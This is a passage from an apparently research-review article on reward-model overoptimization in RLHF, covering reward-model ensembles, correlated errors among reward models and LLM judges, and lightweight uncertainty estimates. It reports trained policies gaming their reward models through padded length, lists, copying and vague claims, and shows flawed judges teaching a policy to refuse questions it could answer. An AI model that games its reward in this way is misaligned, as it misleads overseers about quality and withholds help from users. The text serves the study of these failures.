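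With larger reward models, the pretrain ensembles' scores from the T5 evaluator did not decline at any penalty weight tested. With the largest ones, the score on conversations was still rising at the weakest penalty, 0.01. For policies trained with these largest reward models, the prompted PaLM 2 evaluator also ranked ensembles above single models, but it showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. The T5 evaluator had learned from the same human labels as the reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that such an evaluator can overestimate a policy's performance.

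They then looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed from anything in the human data, using pretrain ensembles of reward models with 770 million parameters. They found five such changes:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the assistant's answers in the human data were in list form, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half were.
- **Length.** Reddit summaries doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing near the length that the policy reached.
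- **Copying.** The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled in length. The human data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- **Brevity.** News summaries became much shorter when the reward was for factual accuracy.
- **Vagueness.** The same news summaries contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes few specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Policies trained on the individual members showed much the same changes, so combining the members gave little protection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the members' scores alone can't reveal an error all members share.

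The T5 evaluator still gave good scores to policies with these changes. The tendency to write lists appeared at a KL weight of 0.05, and the evaluator's score continued to rise when the weight fell to 0.025. Summaries doubled in length at the setting that gave that ensemble its highest evaluator score among those tested. The evaluator may have shared the reward models' biases, or the lists and longer summaries may have been partly real improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues used automatic evaluators throughout, so they didn't measure how people would have rated the responses. The changes show that the policies moved far outside the human data in directions that the reward models scored highly. The falling win rates from PaLM 2 are better evidence that quality suffered.

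The experiments on these changes also used only the average score. Taking the minimum score would not help against a habit that every member rewards, but it might have limited the use of lists. Only three of the five members produced policies that wrote lists about half the time, so the other two may have rewarded lists less.

For news summaries, ensembles of either kind performed only slightly better than single models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded only for accuracy can easily score well by saying very little, and that every reward model leads the policy to do this.

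### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that overoptimization still occurred when a policy was trained against an ensemble with too weak a KL penalty. They differ on whether an ensemble and a small penalty are enough to prevent it. Comparing the studies' KL penalty weights can't settle this, because a weight of 0.01 has a different effect when the rewards are on a different scale.

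Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, even though the members of their ensembles differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, which was the weaker kind of ensemble in the other study. The choice of seeds therefore can't explain their better result and, if anything, makes it more surprising.

The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. As in any gold-model experiment, the gold model may share faults with its proxies, and shared faults don't lower the gold score. The added noise also came from flipping labels at random, which favours no particular type of response and so doesn't lead the members to make the same mistake. People's choices can be biased in one direction, and every member trained on them may acquire the same bias.

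The source of the reward models' training responses may also matter. Coste and colleagues collected their comparisons on responses from the starting policy, so a KL penalty that kept the policy near its start also kept it near the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that preference data usually come from other models, so staying close to the starting policy doesn't guarantee that responses will resemble the training data. A small KL penalty should therefore help more in the gold-model experiments than in ordinary practice.

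The studies also differed in how hard they optimized. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly until it stopped improving at the chosen KL weight. They object that the other study recorded divergence and reward during a single run. Partway through training, a policy may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at its current divergence, including those that exploit reward-model errors. The 10,000-step runs partly address this objection, although the step count alone doesn't show whether training converged.

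For best-of-n, the difference is reversed. Choosing among 64 responses gives a divergence of at most about 3.2, compared with 8.4 for 12,500 responses. The win rates of up to 90% are therefore weak evidence about whether ensembles trained on human labels would also resist overoptimization when choosing among thousands of responses.

The evaluators may also explain part of the gap. In the experiments with human labels, a separate evaluator revealed overoptimization that the T5 evaluator had missed. Coste and colleagues did not check their results with an outside judge, which might have caught errors such as the false location of the Seattle airport.

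Together, the studies support only the claim that ensembles reliably reduce errors that differ between reward models. Most errors in the gold-model experiments are of this type. With human labels, a larger share of the errors seems to be common to all the ensemble's members, and ensembles help less.

### Tests on larger models

Coste and colleagues asked others to repeat their work with larger models and other datasets. Few have done so with full ensembles. Two later papers each include ensembles as a baseline for a new method.

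Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had four members that differed only in their random seeds. Dai and colleagues tested both the minimum and the variance penalty. Most of the baselines overoptimized, and they count the ensembles among them. They argue that an ensemble's members overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

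Their evidence for the role of unfamiliar responses comes from single reward models. They trained each reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. They counted a response as unfamiliar if it contained a token to which the model gave a probability near zero. In three runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving familiar responses, but on only 58% to 62% of those involving unfamiliar ones. This shows that unfamiliar responses are harder to judge, but not how often the members of an ensemble made the same mistake about them.

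Response lengths are more direct evidence. With the variance penalty, responses grew almost to the maximum length the system allowed, as they did with a single reward model and no KL penalty. With the ensemble's minimum reward, they stayed shorter. Writing long responses was also one of the habits that persisted in the experiments with human labels, so reward models often seem to share the error of favoring long answers, at least to the extent that a variance penalty doesn't remove it.

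These results may not contradict the earlier gold-model study. Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization with ensembles when they used no KL penalty, and Dai and colleagues may not have used one either, since the formulas they give for their ensemble baselines don't include it.

Dai and colleagues ran a second experiment without a gold model. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting policy. The last row shows their own method, which assigns a very low value to any token to which its reward model assigns a near-zero probability.

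| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble with the minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Low value for unfamiliar tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The single reward model shows the usual pattern of a small gain followed by a loss. The ensemble stayed slightly above the starting policy throughout, and Dai and colleagues describe its performance as stable, but the last row shows that larger gains were possible with the same data. With only two checkpoints and no margins of error, the fall from 53.2% to 51.8% could be chance. GPT-4o is also not a fully independent judge, because an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4, supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback.

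In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble with the variance penalty as one of the baselines for another method. They tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies with about 1 to 3 billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions, and scored the outputs with a gold model.

Ono and colleagues' own method needs only one reward model. The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The most damaging reward model errors put a response on the wrong side of the average, because training then pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move each response to the other side. The smaller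 the change, the less influence the response has on training.

This method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of the ensemble. The comparison is a little unfair to ensembles because this one had only three members, and Coste and colleagues had found that three worked noticeably worse than four. The ensemble may also have avoided any decline but learned less, as the ensemble with the minimum did in the GPT-4o comparison, so its lower win rate doesn't show that it overoptimized.

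Other recent work on pessimism doesn't use ensembles. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a single reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n would select, while still fitting the human comparisons. They tested it with 1-billion-parameter models. After reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries without a KL penalty, a judge model chose the policy's summaries over human ones 40.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% when the policy was trained the same way with an ordinary reward model. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model raised its figure to 40.2%, so pessimism did about as well as the usual penalty on this measure. None of the methods they compared used an ensemble, so the results don't show whether one pessimistic model is better than the minimum of several ordinary ones.

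The later results broadly agree with the more cautious of the 2023 conclusions. On policies of up to 7 billion parameters, ensembles that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds can slow or prevent a decline, but not reliably, and newer methods often do better. This evidence is weak because it comes from papers that introduce competing methods, whose developers had little reason to find the best settings for an ensemble, and because the policies are far smaller than today's leading models. Neither of the two later papers tested pretrain ensembles, which did best in 2023. Testing them on larger models would require pretraining several large models from scratch, which few research groups could afford.

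## Why do reward models and judges make the same mistakes?

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles offered little protection against habits that nearly all members rewarded, such as writing overlong summaries. An ensemble can help less when its members share more of their errors. Researchers have since measured this overlap in reward models and in judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare responses.

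### Common and individual error

Write q for a response's true reward. The score from member j of an ensemble is then

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where c is the error that all the members make and uⱼ is the error particular to member j. Suppose that the scores have a common zero, that both kinds of error average zero over responses, and that they are unrelated to each other. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows, an ensemble of K members then has

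error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (K − 1)/K

Disagreement here means the variance of the members' scores for one response. The common error c doesn't affect it, because c moves every score by the same amount. If the common error and each member's independent error both have a variance of 1, a single reward model has an error variance of 2 and the average of five has 1.2. Adding more members can't bring it below 1. If the variance of the common error were 4 instead, the error variance for five members would rise to 4.2, but their expected disagreement would still be 0.8.

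Disagreement between reward models measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces, so optimization can still exploit the error they share. Suppose the true reward, the shared error and each model's individual error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Among responses that a single reward model scores highly, a third of the apparent gain is real. With the average of five models, 45% is real, 45% comes from the shared error, and 9% comes from the individual errors. Removing the individual errors would raise the real share to only 50%.

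*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the score of the response selected by best-of-n exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v · log n) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the reward models' average score. The proof assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With n = 1,000, the limit in the example is about 5.3 for one reward model, 4.1 for five and 3.7 for infinitely many.

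No statistic calculated from the members' scores can reveal the common error. Suppose every member gives longer answers higher scores. People may actually prefer longer answers, or every member may overrate them. Moving any amount from q to c leaves all the scores unchanged, so we need evidence from outside the ensemble to tell which explanation is right.

Penalizing disagreement between reward models may still help indirectly. Responses unlike the training data could cause large errors that the models share as well as large errors that differ between them. Disagreement would then be a warning sign of shared errors, even though it doesn't measure them. Experiments have to test whether it is a good warning sign.

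The same split gives a simple measure of how much an ensemble's size is worth. The correlation between two members' errors is ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)), and the average of K members has the same error variance as the average of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

members with independent errors. The formula comes from survey sampling. In the example ρ is 0.5, so five members count as 1.67. Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or about two. However many judges one adds, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which here is about 2.3.

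### An early warning

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement between reward models tracks their errors. They fine-tuned all the models in each ensemble from the same pretrained language model, using people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The predictions were well calibrated on average, so when an ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. But calibration concerns total uncertainty, much of which came from people's inconsistency. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated overall and still give little indication of which predictions are wrong because the models had too little data.

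They first used the disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. From each random batch of 16, the algorithm took the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most, until it had 4,096. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparisons closest to even odds was no better, perhaps because people's answers to these are often nearly random.

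This could have happened even with good uncertainty estimates, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second test in which they knew the right probabilities. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human comparisons, drew new labels from its predictions, and trained ensembles on some of those labels. They then ranked test comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement and by its actual distance from the oracle. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. Even this may overstate how well disagreement tracks error, because mistakes that the ensemble shared with the oracle did not count as errors.

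Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining made the ensemble members too similar, an idea Eisenstein and colleagues later followed up. Fine-tuning works with relatively few comparisons because it stays close to what the language model has already learned, but this also keeps the members close to each other. Gleave and Irving's experiments covered only summarization, where the uncertainty estimates may be unusually poor. Because the correlation rose slowly as members were added, they also suggested that thousands of members might be enough. That seems optimistic, since extra members give a better estimate of how much members differ but no direct information about the error they share.

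There is more direct evidence that reward models inherit errors from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked words about freedom and achievement relatively higher, while those built on Gemma did so for words about love and friendship. The underlying language models' word probabilities showed the same difference before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two base models with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and was hard to train away.

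An ensemble built only on Llama would share Llama's leaning, and disagreement among its members would not reveal it. Adding members built on Gemma would make part of this shared error show up as disagreement, but wouldn't show which leaning was closer to what people want.

### Models from different developers

Combining models from different companies gives less variety than one might expect, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the models' answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

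Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors if they had the same developer or architecture. Models also agreed more if both were accurate, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, counting another model's answer as right whenever it matched the judge's own. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it made the same ones.

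Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a correction for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, their chance agreement is 82%, since they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

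Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their capability, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark free-form answers from 39 others without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after a correction for those models' accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

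*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated the effective number directly for nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. Three of its four tests were language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item in these tasks had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as the right answer. In the fourth test, RewardBench, judges pick the better of two responses, which is the closest of the four to what a reward model does.

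| Test | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Inference (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last three columns give accuracy. The majority vote was clearly worse than the best single judge on three of the tests and about equal on the other, although identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9% of these. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

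Some questions are hard for everyone, which alone would correlate the judges' errors. Kohli grouped questions by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall on each inference test. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges on MNLI to 1.9, and the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each spanned two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that recovered more on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another.

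The exact number depends on the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges with openly available weights counted as about 3.5. All these figures come from ordinary test questions. The judges' shared error could be much larger on responses that a policy has learned to produce because the judges overrate them.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* made similar measurements on reward models. Four reward models from three families counted as about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low, because the true reward was unknown and a separate reward model stood in for it. Any noise in the stand-in makes all the members look wrong in the same direction. Four members with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6, but in the earlier example, stand-in noise with a variance of 1 would reduce the estimate to 1.3.

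A second experiment avoided the problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 questions, and five reward models scored the attempts. At least one attempt was correct for 37% of the questions. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty instead gave 10.8%, a difference easily explained by chance. Averaging beat the typical single reward model by about three percentage points, but the two pessimistic methods added no measurable improvement, as one would expect if the reward models shared most of their remaining errors.

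The shared errors of rival companies' models are harder to explain than those of models in one ensemble. Obvious candidates are that the companies' models learn from much of the same public text and go through similar training, but these studies compare existing models and so can't isolate a cause. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions, and their preliminary results suggest that using a different network architecture may not be enough to make errors differ.

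### What a policy learns from a common mistake

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced such errors from the judge into the policy. They trained two policies, based on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. At its default setting, the main judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain. In one set of runs, Yue and Vance therefore made the judge accept only answers it rated as almost certainly right, about 35% of the total.

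The Llama policy correctly answered twelve questions about the capitals of former states among its 750 training questions. The strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, below the 98% threshold. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had known, but still named those of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

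To show that the twelve verdicts were the cause, they copied a judge's pattern of rejections and changed only those twelve by hand. The policy refused 5% of the questions about other former states' capitals when a lenient grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the same grader rejected them all.

A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, gave almost the same result. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the policies then refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers, but when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

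Errors without a pattern did much less damage. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. Policies trained with it learned to give rewarded wrong answers to the training questions, but on new questions their wrong answers matched the grader's choices no more often than chance. With real judges, about 9% of the effect of rewarding mistakes that only one judge made carried over to new questions, compared with 26% for mistakes the judges shared. An ensemble may therefore be best at removing the errors that would have spread least.

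The damage also did not show up in the usual statistics. The policies refused about as many questions under the judges as under a grader that rejected right answers at random, but they refused different questions. The evidence is limited to short factual answers, and Yue and Vance could not establish whether the same happens in open-ended writing.

### Flawed tests and rubrics

Evaluators can also share an error because they rely on the same test or instructions. Suppose five judges grade a program using the results of the same automatic tests, and none of the tests includes a negative number. All five judges will pass a program that fails only on negative numbers, however different the judges are. The gap in the tests is part of c for every evaluator that relies on them.

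One of the answer keys in Yue and Vance's experiments had such a fault. It accepted an answer only if the wording matched a short list, so it rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate check counted as right. The rejections were spread across all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse in general. The Llama policy declined 70% of new questions and ended slightly worse than before training. In four of six Qwen runs, the policy ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. A panel of judges that consulted this key would have passed the same error on to the policy.

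A rubric (a written list of grading criteria) could have the same effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper "decision models" at grading against rubrics and found that the two kinds of judge often failed on the same items. In five cases, all five judges gave the top mark for coherence to a response whose human label was one level lower. Panels of diverse judges did not help, possibly because the judges' errors were correlated. But the study did not test the effect of rewriting the rubrics, so the judges may have shared these errors for other reasons.

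### What could reduce common error?

Training on different data is the simplest remedy to try, but the evidence that it works is modest. Separate pretraining improved Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles but did not remove the habits that all the members rewarded. Changing only the preference data would probably not fix errors inherited from pretraining, since the difference between Llama and Gemma persisted across the preference datasets that Christian and colleagues used. Kohli's nine judges also made correlated errors, although the companies behind them presumably used different preference data. Greater variety would still be valuable if developers could achieve it, since halving the judges' error correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 3.5.

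Another option is to give evaluators different kinds of evidence. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. The capitals experiment supports this. When Yue and Vance showed the judge a reference answer and left its threshold at the default, the policies kept all the former-state capitals they had known. A much stronger judge did equally well without the reference, so more knowledge can also be enough. But when they made the judge with the reference as strict as the others, its policies again refused former-state capitals more often than present-day ones.

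Yue and Vance also tried rewarding the policy for giving the answer that most of its 32 samples had given before training. On average, this worked about as well as using the answer key, and the policies lost only 9–11% of the former-state capitals. But the samples all come from one model, so they can share its mistakes. On one dataset, the Qwen policy's answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. The method did clearly worse than the answer key on that dataset until Yue and Vance required more agreement.

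Independent evidence can also help measure the errors that ensemble members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes using two separate estimates of the true reward, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge. The method calculates the members' errors relative to each estimate, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Noise in either estimate cancels, provided that the estimates' own errors are unrelated. Suitable estimates are scarce where people most need them. Two held-out reward models ranked mathematics answers somewhat alike, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. Even for mathematics, a useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs of responses, and the experiment had only 80.

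Human audits can find errors that all the models share, and are most useful when they examine categories of response instead of overall accuracy. Yue and Vance recommend checking, before training, which kinds of right answer a judge tends to reject. With strict judges, the counts of these rejections predicted fairly well which kinds of question the Llama policy would later refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten kinds. With a more lenient setting, there were too few refusals to predict.

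People's errors may be less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the inference tests count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. However, the same annotators' majority vote defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. Such mistakes do occur. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its developers thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was an easy sign of accuracy. Auditors under the same pressure would probably have approved the copying too.

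## Can reward uncertainty be estimated without a full ensemble?

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times as much memory as one model and five times as much computation per response. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where every member has to score every response the policy produces. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a 27-billion-parameter language model at 54 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format, so five reward models of that size would need 270 gigabytes. A developer with that much memory could instead train one much larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models also reduce overoptimization.

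Researchers have looked for methods of estimating reward uncertainty that take less compute than a full ensemble. Each method makes an assumption about where a reward model's errors come from, and can miss errors from other sources.

### Several heads or adapters on one network

Most of a reward model is a large network that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. A small final layer, or head, turns the features into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three heads on one shared network and used the lowest of their scores as the reward. Each head adds only a few thousand weights to a network of 1.3 billion.

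Ahmed and colleagues tested this in a gold-model experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads gave better gold scores, similar to those from a full ensemble of three. The heads were trained with one pass through the comparisons, while each member of the full ensemble had three. However, the full ensemble was a fairly weak baseline. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they understood earlier work to show no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had reported that four did noticeably better than three.

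Sharing the network also limits disagreement among the heads. They can differ only in how they weight its features, so if the network gives a true answer and a false one the same features, each head must score the two answers equally.

Low-rank adapters let the ensemble members differ throughout the network. An adapter keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, the adapter has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

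Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five LoRA adapters on one reward model and found that random starting weights did not make them differ enough. Each adapter adds the product of two matrices, B and A, to the model's weights. B starts at zero, so all five adapted models start as the same network, and training changes them only slightly.

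Their remedy was to push the adapters apart during training. They stacked the five A matrices and rewarded a high value of

(sum of the stack's singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

The singular values measure how far the rows of the stack extend in different directions. Suppose each A is a single row of length 1. If all five rows are identical, the only non-zero singular value is √5 and the ratio is 1. If the rows are all at right angles to each other, all five singular values are 1 and the ratio is √5, about 2.24.

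In a gold-model experiment on Reddit summaries, a policy trained on the average score of these diverse adapters still clearly overoptimized. Subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from the average eliminated the decline in gold score. The adapters' diversity also seems to have improved the uncertainty estimate. Their disagreement rose steadily during training, whereas disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly at first and then hardly distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

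However, different adapters don't guarantee informative disagreement. Zhai and colleagues trained the average of the five scores, rather than each member's score, to fit people's choices, so one member can overrate a response while another underrates it, even where there is plenty of data. They also warn that the penalty can be too large for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

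### Merging the members into one model

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores. The developer trains M reward models with weights φ₁ to φ_M, then builds a single model with weights

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Training still costs M times as much, but the merged model needs no more memory or computation than any of its members.

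Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough together that their weights can be averaged. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a poor network, as the two may use the same unit for different purposes. When Ramé and colleagues moved in a straight line from one reward model's weights to another's, accuracy along the way was at least as high as a weighted average of the two models' accuracies. They made the members differ by varying the order of the data, the training settings and the starting point, which they chose from several checkpoints of one earlier fine-tuning run. The members must share their pretraining, so the method can't be used with the pretrain ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

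If the members' weights are close, the merged model's score is approximately the average of their scores. The difference between merging the weights and averaging the scores matters most when some labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels and found that merged models reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same members did, and were more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

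They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. Suppose a fraction p of training runs learn to use some pattern in the data. If we average the scores of many such networks, the pattern keeps a fraction p of its influence. In a merged model it keeps only p², because the first layer has to detect the pattern and the second has to use it, and averaging weakens both. A pattern that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its influence in the ensemble and 4% in the merged model. A pattern that every run learns keeps all its influence in both.

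Merging should therefore suppress errors that differ between members, but not the ones they share. Ramé and colleagues liken their method to others that keep only patterns that hold in several environments, since such patterns are more likely to reflect real causes. But here all the runs learn from the same comparisons, so if the labellers favoured long answers, every run can learn that preference.

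In the main WARM experiment, a large language model labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and later judged the trained policies. The policy trained against a merged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Merging more models delayed the eventual fall in quality, but merging ten gave no higher a peak than merging six. To save computation, the ensemble used for comparison had only two members, so these tests don't show how WARM compares with an ensemble of four or five.

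Google DeepMind used an improved version of WARM to train Gemma 3, a family of openly released models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The rewards came from merged reward models, from running code, and from checking answers to mathematics problems. Google DeepMind credits the models' gains to the training recipe as a whole, so it is unclear how much the merging contributed.

A merged reward model returns a single score, which doesn't measure how much its member models disagree. It may have smaller errors than its members, but a developer can't use it to penalize responses with uncertain rewards without keeping the members as well.

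### Uncertainty in the last layer

The opposite approach estimates uncertainty without ensemble members. It treats the network's features as fixed and applies Bayes' rule only to the head. If z is the list of features for a response and θ is the list of the head's weights, the score is θᵀz, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Inverse reward design used rewards of the same form, with features such as the number of grass cells on a path.

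The exact distribution over θ has no simple formula, but a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights approximates it well when there are plenty of data. Its covariance matrix is H⁻¹, where

H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum is over the training comparisons, with z⁺ for the features of the preferred response and z⁻ for those of the rejected one. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. Each w is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, so comparisons near even odds count most. Since the score is linear in θ, its standard deviation is

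u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose, for example, that the only features are length and politeness. In each of 100 comparisons, one response has length 1 and the other length 0, and both have politeness 1. With λ = 1 and every w set to 1 for simplicity, H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One unit of length adds an uncertainty of √(1/101), about 0.1. One unit of politeness adds an uncertainty of 1, because no comparison showed how politeness affects the reward.

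The calculation takes little compute because the developer can invert H once, before training the policy. With 4,096 features, each response then requires about 17 million multiplications, while running a 7-billion-parameter reward model requires billions for every token.

The weakness is the assumption that the score is linear in the right features. In the example, a response of length 10 has an uncertainty of about 1. If each unit of length is worth 0.5, its score is 5, and subtracting the uncertainty still leaves 4. The estimate covers uncertainty about how much each unit of length is worth, but not the possibility that longer answers eventually become worse. Gao and colleagues attributed much of overoptimization to this kind of error. A real network's features need not grow in proportion to length, which may make the problem milder. But if they omit something people care about, the uncertainty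 in θ can't reflect the omission, just as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot could not represent a danger that it perceived only as a mixture of colours.

### The worst case for a whole policy

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) used a last-layer uncertainty estimate to train policies. It first checked the estimate in a gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As the policy trained, the uncertainty tended to rise with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together roughly as large as the single reward model, tracked the gap less well. On summaries, this disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five models.

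Their training method, AdvPO, looks for the head weights that are worst for the policy as a whole. Write g for the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. AdvPO considers every set of head weights within a certain distance of the trained weights θ̂ and maximizes the lowest value that θᵀg can take, which is

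θ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

minus the usual KL penalty. The constant b sets the size of the region, and M summarizes the features in the training data.

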